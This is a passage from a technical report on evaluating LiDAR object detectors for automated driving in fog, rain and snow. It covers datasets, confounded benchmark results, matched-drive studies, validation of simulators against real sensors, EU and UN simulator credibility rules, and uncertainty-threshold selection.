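| CADC+ (2025) | 32 | Waterloo, Ontario | Snow and clear | 74 pairs of sequences; clear training frames only partly annotated | Snowy or clear |
| K-Radar (2022) | 64 and 128 | South Korea | Fog, rain, sleet, snow, night | 35,000 frames in 58 sequences | Descriptions; snowfall above or below 1 cm per hour |
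| Boreas | 128 | Toronto | Snow, rain, night | No 3D boxes for snow | One description per drive |
| CADC (2020) | 32 | Waterloo, Ontario | Snow | 7,000 frames in 74 sequences | Snow points per frame, in later work |
| Seeing Through Fog (2020) | 64 and 32 | Northern Europe | Fog, rain, snow, clear | About 12,000 samples, plus 1,500 from a fog chamber | Categories such as "dense fog" |
| nuScenes (2020) | 32 | Boston, Singapore | Rain, night | 40,000 frames in all conditions | Words in the scene description |
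| Waymo Open (2020) | 64 | US cities; rainy domain from Kirkland, Washington | Rain, night | 230,000 frames, mostly dry | Categories, no rain rate |

These datasets provide less evidence than their frame counts suggest. K-Radar has about 3,600 foggy frames, but they come from only six drives. Seeing Through Fog has about 4,700 annotated frames in snow, but Tang and colleagues note that the snowfall is lighter than in CADC.

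Two datasets from 2026 are too new to have independent detector results. *Release of Snowy Scenes* (Aksoy, 2026) announced 22,000 samples from several sensors, all recorded in real snow in Finland. *Fog-FWL* (2026) stores the full waveform of each echo (its strength over time), whereas an ordinary LiDAR keeps only the peaks. In dense fog, the usual peak search discarded most echoes from objects. Stored waveforms would let a tester try other processing on the same drive, but the real recordings so far contain only artificial fog.

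### Detector results on K-Radar

K-Radar has the widest range of weather, and several papers report LiDAR results for each condition. The table shows AP in per cent for 3D boxes around cars, with the most recently published results first.

| Detector and source | Clear | Overcast | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel R-CNN, 2026 papers | 81.8 | 69.6 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 46.9 | 54.8 | 37.2 |
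| TED-S, 2026 papers | 74.3 | 68.8 | 45.7 | 53.6 | 44.8 | 63.4 | 36.7 |
| CasA, 2026 papers | 82.2 | 65.6 | 44.4 | 53.7 | 49.9 | 62.7 | 36.9 |
| RTNH with LiDAR input, *L4DR* | 39.8 | 46.3 | 59.8 | 28.2 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.6 |
| PointPillars, *L4DR* | 21.8 | 28.0 | 28.2 | 27.2 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 12.9 |
| PointPillars, Paek and colleagues | 52.3 | 56.0 | 42.2 | 44.5 | 22.7 | 40.6 | 29.7 |

*DinoRADE* (2026) and *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) both report the results in the first three rows, but the detectors date from 2021 and 2022. These rows probably use an IoU threshold of 0.3, because the radar results in the same table match that threshold. *L4DR* (2024) requires 0.5, while Paek and colleagues require 0.3. The different thresholds may explain much of the 30-point difference between the two PointPillars results in clear weather.

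In every row, the detector loses more than a third of its clear-weather AP in heavy snow. Part of that loss comes from snow building up on the sensor. Paek and colleagues found the front of their sensors covered after five minutes of driving in heavy snow. Sleet also froze onto the LiDAR, whereas raindrops slid off. The team suggests adding a wiper. The scores for sleet and heavy snow may therefore be a poor guide to how a LiDAR with a heated or self-cleaning cover would perform.

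The PointPillars result in *L4DR* also depends on whether the evaluation compares boxes in 3D or from above. AP for 3D boxes falls from 21.8 in clear weather to 12.9 in heavy snow, but AP for boxes seen from above rises from 48.2 to 53.8. The detector apparently places the boxes well on the ground but gets their height wrong. Height matters little for braking, so the 3D score overstates the danger.

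The results conflict most in fog, where Voxel R-CNN loses 33 points and RTNH gains 20 on the same dataset. In rain, RTNH loses 12 points in 3D evaluation but gains 8 in bird's-eye-view evaluation.

### Better scores in worse weather

Fog can appear to help detection in K-Radar, perhaps because the foggy drives were recorded in a different region from the clear-weather ones. According to K-Radar's list of recordings, all 19 clear-weather drives took place in the city of Daejeon, and all six foggy ones in Gangwon, a snowy province. Four of the foggy drives were on mountain roads and two were beside roadside parking spaces, while no clear-weather drive was on either kind of road. The foggy drives also all took place by day, but seven of the clear-weather ones were at night.

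Radar can be used to check how hard the scenes are, because its waves are about 4 millimetres long and pass through fog with little loss. The radar detector of Leitgeb and colleagues scored 60.7 in clear weather and 85.4 in fog. Since fog does not improve radar, the annotated cars in the foggy drives must be easier to detect. For the LiDAR detectors that lost about 30 points, the fog itself may have lowered scores by more than that, because the easier scenes would have partly offset its effect.

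*L4DR* attributes the effect to the distribution of annotated objects. In clear weather, 36.8% of them are within 25 metres and 26.8% are beyond 50 metres. In bad weather, the shares are 40.0% and 22.7%. This shift is too small to explain the radar result. If a detector found 90% of near objects, 70% of those at medium range and 40% of distant ones, recall would rise only from 69% to 71%. The figures combine all kinds of bad weather, so the shift could be larger in fog alone, but the traffic and the roads probably matter too. *DinoRADE* attributes its good pedestrian results in fog to simple scenes.

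*L4DR* added simulated fog to recordings from a Dutch dataset, changing nothing else, and the contradiction disappeared. PointPillars scored 73.5 for cars without fog, and 72.7, 51.4, 31.9 and 8.8 at visibilities of roughly 100, 50, 30 and 15 metres.

Snow shows a similar pattern. Yang and Bos found that the average number of points per car rose with the amount of snow in the Michigan frames (a correlation of 0.82). The correlation between snow and the cars' distance was −0.28 and not significant. But the p-values correspond to only ten levels of snow, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant. The cars in the snowiest frames could therefore still have been somewhat closer.

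When nobody can repeat the drives, a statistical model can account for some of these differences. In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) train a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict detection errors from properties of the object and its surroundings. They then use Shapley values to divide each prediction among the properties that contributed to it. Yang and Bos used this method when they found that snowfall hardly mattered compared with the number of points on a car.

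Snow could still harm detection despite that result, because bad weather acts partly by reducing the number of points. If fog removes 40 of a car's 50 points and the detector misses the car, a model that includes the point count can predict the miss from the ten remaining points, without any data on fog. The miss is then attributed to the low point count instead of the fog. To measure the full effect of weather, the tester has to leave the point count out of the model and adjust only for factors that weather cannot change, such as the car's distance and size.

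Night results, such as Noah's low AP on nuScenes, need the same care before anyone blames the darkness.

### Objects that annotators miss

Measured recall is too high if annotators miss the same cars in fog that the detector misses. K-Radar partly avoids this problem because its annotators used the radar image and the dashboard camera to draw boxes for objects that sleet or snow had removed from the LiDAR scan. They gave these vehicles a preset height for their type, which may be another reason the 3D scores in heavy snow are lower than the bird's-eye-view scores.

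*RADIATE* (2020) relies on radar even more. Its annotators checked the camera images, then drew more than 200,000 boxes on radar images recorded in conditions including fog, rain and snow. But these boxes have no height, so testers cannot use them to check the height of a LiDAR detection.

Labels can be incomplete even when a second sensor is used to make them. K-Radar's maintainers have revised the labels several times, once by adding missing boxes with an automated process that used LiDAR and camera data. *DinoRADE* still found correct detections without a matching box, especially on parked cars and oncoming traffic, and each of these counts as a false detection. Its radar-camera detector scored 69.7 for cars in fog with label version 1.1 and 83.8 with version 2.1. The second test also covered more object classes, so the labels may not explain all of the difference. Even so, the difference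 is large enough that scores from different label versions should not appear in the same table.

The evaluation area also limits what these tests can show about the overtaking example. K-Radar has boxes up to 120 metres away, but the usual evaluation covers only the first 72 metres and a strip 12.8 metres wide. None of the scores above shows whether a detector would find the oncoming truck at 130 metres.

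### Rare conditions and ageing sensors

Even a large dataset may have almost no examples of a particular object in some kinds of weather. *DinoRADE* reports an AP of 0 for pedestrians in rain and 51 in fog. Pedestrians made up 24% of the training objects in fog and none in rain, so these scores don't show that rain is worse than fog. The dense-fog test set of Hahner and colleagues has only 28 cyclists, which is too few to measure recall precisely. If a detector found 22 of them, its recall would be 79%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 90%, even if all 28 appeared in separate drives.

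Recordings with the same weather label can also differ greatly in severity. *RAF* re-sorted K-Radar's 58 sequences by how much the weather obscured the camera image and found 21 clean, 9 fully obscured and 28 mixed. A LiDAR test could label the state of the sensor cover in a similar way, for example by the share of beams that return no point from a nearby wall.

The sensors used in old recordings also go out of date. CADC was recorded in 2018 and 2019 with a 32-beam LiDAR. A current sensor with more beams would put more points on a distant car, and could produce more or fewer false points in rain, depending on its signal processing. An old dataset can help a tester choose between detectors, but a SOTIF argument also requires drives with the LiDAR that the vehicle will carry.

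### Repeated routes and reference sensors

Tang and colleagues reduced the differences in road and traffic by pairing each of CADC's 74 snowy sequences with a clear one. They had more than 400 clear sequences from the same car, recorded on four days among the snowy ones. For each snowy path *s* and clear path *c*, they calculated

cover(*s*, *c*, *θ*) = points of *s* within a distance *θ* of *c* / all points of *s*,

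after spacing the points evenly along the road, so that a car waiting at a traffic light did not count many times over. A small *θ* requires the same lane, while a larger one also accepts a neighbouring lane. They chose the clear drive with the best coverage and settled ties by looking at the traffic.

They found no close match for 21 of the 74 sequences. For 15 of these they used a similar place, such as another car park, and for the other six they matched only the kind of traffic. Cars also moved faster in the clear recordings, and more of them were in motion. But the distribution of points per box was almost identical in the two sets.

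Tang and colleagues then trained the VoxelNeXt detector on either clear or snowy drives and tested it on both.

| Training data | AP on clear drives | AP on snowy drives |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 73.5 | 64.2 |
| Snowy | 69.2 | 67.4 |

Snow lowers the AP of the detector trained in clear weather by about nine points. Training on snow recovers three of them, which roughly indicates how much better training data can help. The other six probably come from lost or false LiDAR points and from remaining differences in traffic. These AP values exclude boxes with five or fewer LiDAR points. When those boxes are included, snow lowers AP from 53.0 to 44.4, a similar absolute drop but a larger relative one (16% instead of 13%).

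Yang and Bos found that AP rose with snowfall on CADC too, which seems to conflict with this result, but they compared lighter with heavier snow, while Tang and colleagues compared snow with clear air. Detectors can do worse in snow overall and still do better in the snowiest frames if those frames contain cars that are easier to detect. The paired result is the better estimate of how much snow degrades detection, though it depends on 14 pairs of test drives and snow from only three days.

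Snowy scans with the snow filtered out cannot replace scans recorded in clear weather. A detector trained on CADC scans that a neural network had filtered scored 68.8 on real clear drives, close to the 69.2 of a detector trained on the unfiltered scans.

Driving a fixed route many times makes matching easier. *Ithaca365* (2022) does this in sun, rain, snow and at night, and reports AP separately for different distances. But its detection test uses only 175 point clouds, and Tang and colleagues count about 1,800 annotated frames in snow.

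A team that records its own data can combine a fixed route with reference sensors. For the overtaking example, the cyclist and the truck could each carry a precise satellite receiver, so their positions are known in any fog and at any distance. A visibility meter on the car would record the MOR every second. Staging the pass is still too dangerous, but the truck can approach in its own lane while the test car stays behind the cyclist. Repeating this on ten foggy and ten clear days would give better evidence of the detection distance than thousands of frames from one foggy morning.

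### What Waymo reports about its tests

Companies that operate automated vehicles drive far more in bad weather than researchers do, but they publish little that another team could check. Waymo states in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its vehicles already handle rain, fog and sandstorms and that it is preparing them for snow. It reports driving tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It combines these drives with simulation and closed-course tests, including tests on ice.

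Waymo continued testing the following winter. Hunt (2026), writing for PhillyVoice, describes Waymo footage from six locations, released in March 2026. In Philadelphia, the car travelled with a driver on board along a freshly ploughed street with a dusting of snow. Conditions were harder in New York, Denver and Detroit. Waymo said it was using the winter's data to adjust battery charging and where passengers get in and out.

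These statements are about the whole vehicle. Waymo uses cameras and radar as well as LiDAR, cleans and heats the sensors automatically, and slows the car when the road is slippery. A safe drive in snow doesn't show that the LiDAR detector found every car, because radar may have found one that the LiDAR detector missed. Waymo doesn't report recall, false detections per hour or snowfall rates.

The distance is also short for a statistical argument. By the rule from the emergency-brake example, even 90,000 miles without a particular hazardous event would show, with 95% confidence, only that the event happens less than once in 30,000 miles. This bound would hold only for the mix of snow on those roads. Waymo does not report how many such events occurred.

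## Checking whether simulated results predict real ones

Simulated tests can replace real drives only if the simulator predicts how the detector behaves on real roads. To check this, a developer can compare simulated point clouds with real ones, compare a detector's scores on matched scenes, or compare the conclusions a tester would draw from each kind of test. The last comparison is the most relevant to safety but needs the most data. The other two are easier and help explain a mismatch.

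### Measuring a rain and fog model against a real sensor

To check a sensor model, engineers place a target in front of a real LiDAR, measure the weather and rebuild the same scene in the simulator. Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues (2023) did this for the Blickfeld Cube 1, one of the sensors from the Darmstadt airfield, in *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect on the Performance*. The team included the manufacturer, so the virtual sensor could reproduce the real one's signal processing as well as its scan pattern. The target, a dark plate that reflects 3% of the light, stood 5 to 20 metres away in a Japanese rain hall and 15.3 metres away in a German fog facility.

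They compared the points using two ratios and the error in distance:

detection rate = points on the target in rain / points on the target in dry air,

false detection rate = false points in front of the target / points on the target in dry air.

They also compared the raw signal, before the sensor extracts points from it. This helps to locate faults, because a correct raw echo with wrong points suggests an error in the simulated processing. For each measure, they averaged the disagreement as

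error = (1/*n*) · Σ |real − simulated| / real.

| Measure | Error in rain | Error in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening of the signal | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Detection rate | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| False detection rate | 14.7% | 48.2% |

The 2.1% error in the detection rate is low largely because many of the cases were easy. It matches the average difference over all 20 combinations of distance and rain rate, including dry air, and both sensors had a detection rate of 100% in ten of these. At 15 metres in rain of 16 mm/h, the real sensor lost 10.7% of its points on the plate and the simulated one lost 3.3%. Over the eight rainy combinations at 15 and 20 metres, the average loss was 14% for the real sensor and 9% for the simulated one, so the simulator reproduced only about two-thirds of the loss.

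The simulation also tended to understate the effect of rain. The simulated detection rate was never below the real one, and the simulated sensor recorded fewer false points in 15 of the 16 rainy combinations. A detector tested on these scans would therefore face milder rain than the stated rainfall rate implies. The distance errors matter less, since even at 20 metres in the heaviest rain they were 4.9 centimetres for the real sensor and 2.8 centimetres for the simulated one.

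The rain figures in the table depend on simulating the right drop sizes. Haider and colleagues measured the drop sizes in the hall and gave the simulated rain the same distribution. When they instead used the Marshall-Palmer distribution, a standard formula that derives drop sizes from the rain rate, the error in signal weakening rose from 16.2% to 31.6%. A validation at "30 mm/h" in a hall may therefore not hold for natural rain at the same rate.

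In fog, the simulated number of false points differed from the measured number by almost half. Haider and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of scattering and to not having measured the droplet sizes. The lack of droplet measurements is the more convincing explanation, because random variation should largely average out over many scans.

None of these measurements extends beyond 20 metres, and the effect of an error in simulated signal weakening grows with distance. Suppose a simulator underestimates the extinction coefficient by 14% in fog with an MOR of 200 metres. The echo of an object 20 metres away would be 9% too strong, but the echo of the truck at 130 metres would be 73% too strong. The recordings by Linnhoff and colleagues would allow a harder test, because they combine natural weather with boards 50 to 66 metres away.

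Many weather models have not been checked against real-world results. Haider and colleagues list twelve earlier models, six of which were validated only by simulation.

### The same detector on matched scenes

A sensor model can have errors that don't affect the detector, or be nearly right and still cause it to make errors. The next check is therefore to run the same detector on real and simulated versions of the same scenes. If the scenes don't match, a difference in traffic can look like a fault in the simulator. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi et al., 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which detectors trained on CARLA scans reached a mean AP of up to 87% on CARLA but no more than 19% on KITTI. The two datasets differ in their roads and cars as well as their sensors, so these results can't show how much of the drop comes from the simulated LiDAR.

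*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) shows how to build matched scenes from ordinary recordings. The method locates a South Korean driving clip on a simulator's map of two urban districts and replaces each annotated object with the most similar model in the simulator's library. It positions the model by its near corner, presumably so that the surface facing the LiDAR stays at the right distance even if the model and the real vehicle differ in length. It then moves the virtual LiDAR so that the corners of the real and simulated boxes match as closely as possible. It discards any clip that leaves the map for even one frame.

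Huch and colleagues had an easier scene to copy. They recorded autonomous race cars on an oval track in Las Vegas in 2022, then replayed the cars' satellite-measured positions in a simulator with a model of the same track and car. They selected 6,000 of the almost 33,000 pairs of real and simulated scans. They trained each of two detectors five times on the real scans and five times on the simulated ones, and tested every trained detector on both. The table shows mean AP₄₀ at an IoU of 0.7.

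| Detector | Training data | AP on real scans | AP on simulated scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | Real | 52.0 | 62.5 |
| PointRCNN | Simulated | 38.2 | 96.8 |
| PointPillars | Real | 41.1 | 20.7 |
| PointPillars | Simulated | 13.4 | 98.2 |

The rows with real training data matter most for SOTIF testing because they correspond to testing a finished detector in a simulator. PointRCNN scored about 10 points higher in the simulator than on real data, while PointPillars scored 20 points lower. A tester therefore can't correct one detector's simulated scores by a fixed amount measured on another. At an IoU of 0.5, PointPillars scored almost the same on both versions (69.2 and 68.7), so it seems to have found the simulated cars about as well as the real ones but placed their boxes less accurately.

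Some of these differences come from an error in the real boxes that the simulated boxes don't have. Huch and colleagues generated the real boxes from satellite positions that were not synchronised with the LiDAR, and in one frame the box was about 0.8 metres off. For a car 4.88 metres long, a shift of that size along its length lowers the IoU of an otherwise perfect detection to 0.72.

*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) also found mundane causes. It trained detectors on simulated copies of two roadside LiDAR sites and identified four differences that determined the detectors' scores on real scans. The copies had no walking pedestrians. Their frames contained about 220,000 points, compared with 50,000 in the test frames. Their objects were smaller and sparser than real ones, with tighter boxes, and one copy was offset from the real sensor's coordinates. None of these differences involves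 weather, so a tester should rule out such problems before adding rain.

### General measures of similarity

Engineers also use measures that compare two whole point clouds without a detector. The Chamfer distance is the sum of the distances, usually squared, from each point to the nearest point in the other cloud. The earth mover's distance is the average distance the points would have to move to turn one cloud into the other.

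Huch and colleagues tested both measures on two modified versions of their simulated scans. In one, they shifted the points randomly along the beam, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. In the other, they deleted 20% of the points at random. Training on the noisy scans raised PointRCNN's AP on real scans from 38.2 to 41.6, while deleting points made no clear difference (37.6). The Chamfer distance to the real scans fell more when they deleted points (1.9%) than when they added noise (0.2%), so in this test it didn't predict which change would improve detection.

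They blame its sensitivity to outliers. With squared distances, one stray point 50 metres from its nearest neighbour counts as much as a million points that are 5 centimetres off. The earth mover's distance did improve with the noisy scans, but by less than 0.1%, so it would be hard to base a pass mark on it.

Neither measure weights the points on a car more heavily than other points. In a scan of 75,000 points, a distant cyclist may account for ten, and losing all ten would hardly change the total.

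### Whether simulation shows the damage that rain does

A simulator can pass a comparison in clear weather and still give a wrong answer about rain. Suppose a tester runs the same model file on matched scenes and obtains these AP values, which are invented:

| Scans | Clear | Rain | Loss in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 85 | 83 | 2 |
| Real | 80 | 60 | 20 |

In clear weather, the simulated score is only 5 points too high, which many developers would accept. But rain costs the detector 2 points in simulation and 20 on the road. The quantity to check is the difference between the losses:

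(85 − 83) − (80 − 60) = −18.

The simulator reproduces only 2 of the 20 points lost in rain. If its scores were 95 in clear weather and 75 in rain, both would be 15 points too high, but the loss would be exactly right. That simulator would be better for studying the effect of rain, because the constant offset cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

The tester should decide in advance whether to compare losses in points or as a share of the clear-weather score. A fall from 80 to 60 is a loss of 20 points, or a quarter, but a quarter of 95 is almost 24 points. If the simulated and real clear-weather scores differ in this way, a simulator can be right on one scale and slightly wrong on the other.

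All four values also have sampling error. If each real score has a standard error of 3 points and each simulated score 1 point, and the errors are independent, the difference between the losses has a standard error of √(9 + 9 + 1 + 1), or about 4.5 points. Its 95% interval is about 9 points either way, so an 18-point discrepancy could be distinguished from sampling error, but a 5-point one could not. More simulated frames would barely narrow the interval, because most of the error comes from the real drives.

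Neither study provides the results needed for such a table, because Haider and colleagues used no detector and Huch and colleagues didn't vary the weather. Huch and colleagues did vary distance, and found a similar pattern. When they trained and tested PointRCNN on real scans, AP fell from 90.4 within 33 metres to 16.3 beyond 67 metres. When they trained and tested it on simulated scans, AP fell only from 99.9 to 89.5. The gap between simulated and real results therefore grew from less than 10 points at close range to 73 points at long range. Part of the real loss comes from label errors, which were more common far away, and the two detectors had different training data. Even so, checking this simulator only on nearby cars would have made its results seem a better predictor of real ones than they were.

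With weather augmentation, the design needs only three scores, because the real clear scan also serves as the simulated one. Matched Canadian drives from Tang and colleagues already provide the real clear and real snow scores, and the snow score is about nine points lower. A tester could add simulated snow to the same clear drives and see whether the score drops by as much. Even an accurate model of falling snow might produce a smaller drop, because it leaves out snow on the sensor cover.

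### The same rankings and the same failures

When developers use tests to choose between detectors or to decide which weather needs more work, the order of the scores matters more than their size. In the race-car study, a team that trained and tested only in simulation would have picked PointPillars, which scored 98.2 to the other detector's 96.8. On real scans, the same trained networks scored 13.4 and 38.2, so PointPillars would have been a much worse choice. The versions trained on real data ranked the same on real and simulated scans, but the gap between them grew from 11 points on real scans to 42 on simulated ones.

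A tester needs enough weather conditions to check whether a simulator ranks them correctly. With three conditions, a random ranking has a 1 in 6 chance of being correct. With the six weather settings proposed for the motorway test, the chance is 1 in 720.

Even equal scores can hide different failures. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 matched cars in real rain, and also 20 in simulated rain:

| | Missed in simulated rain | Found in simulated rain |
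|---|---|---|
| **Missed in real rain** | 4 | 16 |
| **Found in real rain** | 16 | 64 |

Recall is 80% in both simulation and reality, but only four cars are missed in both. That overlap would be expected by chance, since the detector misses a fifth of the cars in simulation, and a fifth of the 20 cars missed in reality is four. Engineers using this simulator would mostly investigate the wrong cars. If 16 of the 20 matched, recall would be the same, but the simulator would be useful for finding weaknesses.

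Raindrops fall differently each time, so a tester can't expect simulated and real misses to match exactly. A fairer comparison is to simulate each scene many times and estimate how often the detector misses each car. If the simulation predicts real results, the detector should also miss the cars with high simulated miss rates more often on the road.

### Realistic scans and useful training data

Published simulators are often supported by evidence that their scans look real or that training on them improves a detector, rather than evidence that simulated test results predict real ones. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) provides both of the usual kinds. Its learned simulator closely reproduces the intensity patterns of real snow in CADC and real rain in Boreas, and detectors trained with its data performed about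 as well as detectors trained on real data. This result is valuable for teams that need training data.

Simulated scans can have the right overall distribution of intensity while the few points on a distant tyre or a dark jacket are wrong. Whether the detector finds the object depends on those points, so a match in the overall distribution doesn't tell a tester how many cars a detector will miss in a given rain. Judging scans by eye has the same weakness. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a 2026 survey, rightly lists Waymo's post about its World Model, a driving simulator, as a "Capability announcement, not independent validation".

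Unrealistic data can also improve training. Hahner and colleagues found that even a rule-of-thumb fog simulation helped. Varied disturbances can train a network to rely less on any single point, whether or not they resemble rain. In the race-car study, 2-centimetre noise improved detection on real scans, even though distant cars kept a recognisable shape only in the simulation. A simulator that greatly exaggerates rain might therefore train a robust detector but give far too pessimistic test results. Conversely, a perfectly accurate simulator might not improve a detector already trained on plenty of real rain data.

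If developers validate a weather model on the same recordings they fitted it to, close agreement shows mainly that the fit worked. Validation requires recordings from other drives, preferably on other days and at other distances.

### What EU and UN rules require of a simulator

Regulators face the same question when a manufacturer submits simulated tests for approval. Part 4 of Annex III to Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles, sets out a credibility assessment. It lists five properties to examine: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces the target data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's ODD and the purpose of the assessment. The result defines the limits within which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence.

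The manufacturer has to choose measures for comparing a LiDAR simulator with reality, such as a detection rate, and set thresholds for them. It may validate the sensor and weather models separately or together. It also has to identify the parameters that most influence the results, estimate the uncertainty and, depending on how large the uncertainty is, add safety margins. If the simulated distance at which the detector finds the truck is uncertain by 15 metres, for example, and overtaking requires 130 metres, the manufacturer could demand 145 metres in simulation. One suggested way to estimate uncertainty is to compare different modelling approaches. For example, the two fog fits by Teufel and colleagues differ by a factor of almost eight at a visibility of 200 metres.

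The regulation requires the manufacturer to justify that its tolerance for disagreement between simulation and reality is acceptable for the objective of the test, but sets no numerical limit. In the invented example, a tolerance of 5 points in clear weather might be defensible for a test in clear weather, but not for a claim about rain. The approval authority assesses the documentation and may run its own physical tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, mainly to add technical requirements for automated valet parking, but left the credibility assessment unchanged.

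The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops international vehicle rules, has followed with its own framework. Its vehicle forum adopted the framework on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). An amendment described in *ADS* (2026), a record on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, requires them to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Japan's representative presented the amendment to the forum as part of the text for adoption, according to the site's session report.

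The UN Regulation is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the draft was received on 28 July 2026 and will count as adopted unless there are objections within six months, so late January 2027 at the earliest. The accompanying guidance, which covers simulation credibility, was also still a draft when GlobalAutoRegs summarised it, and its status is on the agenda of a working group meeting from 7 to 11 December 2026. Separate work is under way to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* records that, after a workshop in May 2026, the participants still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels.

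### Inside and outside the validated range

The case for simulation is that real driving alone can't cover enough distance, and no test track can repeat the same fog with twenty arrangements of traffic. If a simulator has correctly predicted the loss of detection at visibilities of 50, 100 and 200 metres, for cars up to 80 metres away, there is little reason to distrust it inside that envelope, for example at 150 metres of visibility and 60 metres of distance. Signal loss changes smoothly between the tested points, and a few real drives can confirm the result. Defenders can add that real tests also have gaps, such as missing labels in fog and differences between drives other than the weather.

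Critics can object that an envelope covers only the quantities someone thought to measure. A simulator produces only the effects its developers built into it. If they left out ice on the sensor cover, simulated winter drives won't reveal that ice blocks the LiDAR after five minutes. This matters especially for SOTIF, which also requires a search for unknown hazardous scenarios. The EU regulation calls for enough validation scenarios that the simulator will perform "in the same manner" outside them, but testing inside a range can't prove that. The UN requirement to identify limitations has a similar weakness, because a manufacturer can document only the limitations it knows about. More broadly, FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation, calls the new UN rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation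 of this technology".

The critics' argument is strongest when the detector passes a simulated test. It may find a truck in every run only because the simulator lacks the effect that would have hidden it. If the detector instead misses the truck in an untested mixture of spray and fog, engineers can try to reproduce the failure on a track, and they lose little if it turns out to be an artefact of the simulation.

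A developer can extend the range of conditions in which the simulator is validated by recording predictions before a winter test campaign. The team would write down how much recall it expects the detector to lose at each visibility and distance, then compare those figures with the losses measured on the drives. Correct predictions in conditions not used to build the simulator are better evidence than a close fit to old recordings, and a wrong prediction shows where the validated range ends.

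## Testing whether a performance target still holds in rain or at distance

Suppose the performance target is that at most 1% of the boxes a detector passes to the planner are wrong. If the detector makes more errors than that, the software can still meet the target by withholding the most uncertain boxes. The supplier records drives, calculates an uncertainty value for every box, and chooses a threshold above which the software rejects a box. A threshold chosen in clear weather has to be tested in rain to check whether the error rate among the accepted boxes stays within 1%.

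In their October 2026 paper, Patel and Jung run this test for PointPillars. They transfer thresholds between near and far distances, between clear weather and rain, and, as a control, between two datasets.

### Uncertainty from four networks

To expose overconfident boxes, Patel and Jung train an ensemble, a group of four PointPillars networks with different random starting weights, and compare their outputs. The software matches each box from the first network with boxes from the other three that overlap it with an IoU of at least 0.5. If at least three of the four networks contribute a box, the software averages the boxes into one detection. A car that the first network misses never becomes a detection, even if the other three find it.

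Two indicators measure the uncertainty of a detection. The spatial indicator grows as the boxes disagree about position and size:

*u*_s = 1 − average IoU over all pairs of contributing boxes.

The existence indicator grows as the networks become less confident that there is a car:

*u*_e = 1 − (sum of the confidence scores) / 4.

A network that outputs no box is given a confidence of zero. Suppose three networks find a car with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the three pairs of boxes have IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Then *u*_s is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and *u*_e is 1 − 2.4/4 = 0.4.

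Anyone with the four networks can recalculate these values, unlike the masses in the Dempster-Shafer analysis by Patel and Jung. But the indicators only measure disagreement between networks with the same structure and training data. If all four have learned to mistake a dense plume of spray for a car, they may agree on the box, and both indicators will then be low.

### The false acceptance proportion

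The software accepts a detection if its indicator is at or below the threshold. Patel and Jung then calculate the false acceptance proportion (FAP):

FAP = average over frames of (wrong accepted detections / all accepted detections).

Suppose the software accepts ten boxes in one frame, one of which is wrong, and two in the next, one of which is also wrong. In a third frame it accepts none, which counts as zero. The FAP is (0.1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 20%, although only 2 of the 12 accepted boxes, or 17%, are wrong. A wrong box therefore counts for more in a frame with few accepted boxes.

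A very strict threshold can keep the FAP low by leaving most frames without an accepted box. If only one frame in 200 has an accepted box, the FAP cannot exceed 0.5%, even if every accepted box is wrong. Patel and Jung therefore also report retention, the share of correct detections that the threshold accepts.

### Choosing a threshold with Learn then Test

If the supplier tries many thresholds on the recorded frames and keeps the highest one that meets the limit, that threshold may have passed by luck. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often this happens outside driving. In artificial data with 200 calibration points and a 5% limit on errors, thresholds chosen this way exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials.

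*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses hypothesis tests to guard against choices that look good only by chance. Patel and Jung apply this method.

1. They fix a list of 100 candidate thresholds without using the data that will select one.
2. They start with the strictest candidate and assume that its FAP is above the limit *α*. From the selection data they calculate a p-value, which is small if so few wrong detections would be unlikely under that assumption.
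3. If the p-value is at most *δ*, here 5%, the candidate passes and they test the next one.
4. They stop at the first failure and use the last candidate that passed.

Testing the candidates in a fixed order needs less data than testing all 100 separately, which would require each p-value to be below 0.05/100 = 0.0005 under a standard correction for lucky results. In a fixed order, the procedure can select a threshold that truly exceeds the limit only if the first such candidate passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The selected threshold therefore meets the limit with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the distribution of the per-frame values. This holds only if the frames are independent draws from one distribution and the threshold is later used on data from that same distribution.

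### Why the guarantee doesn't extend to rain

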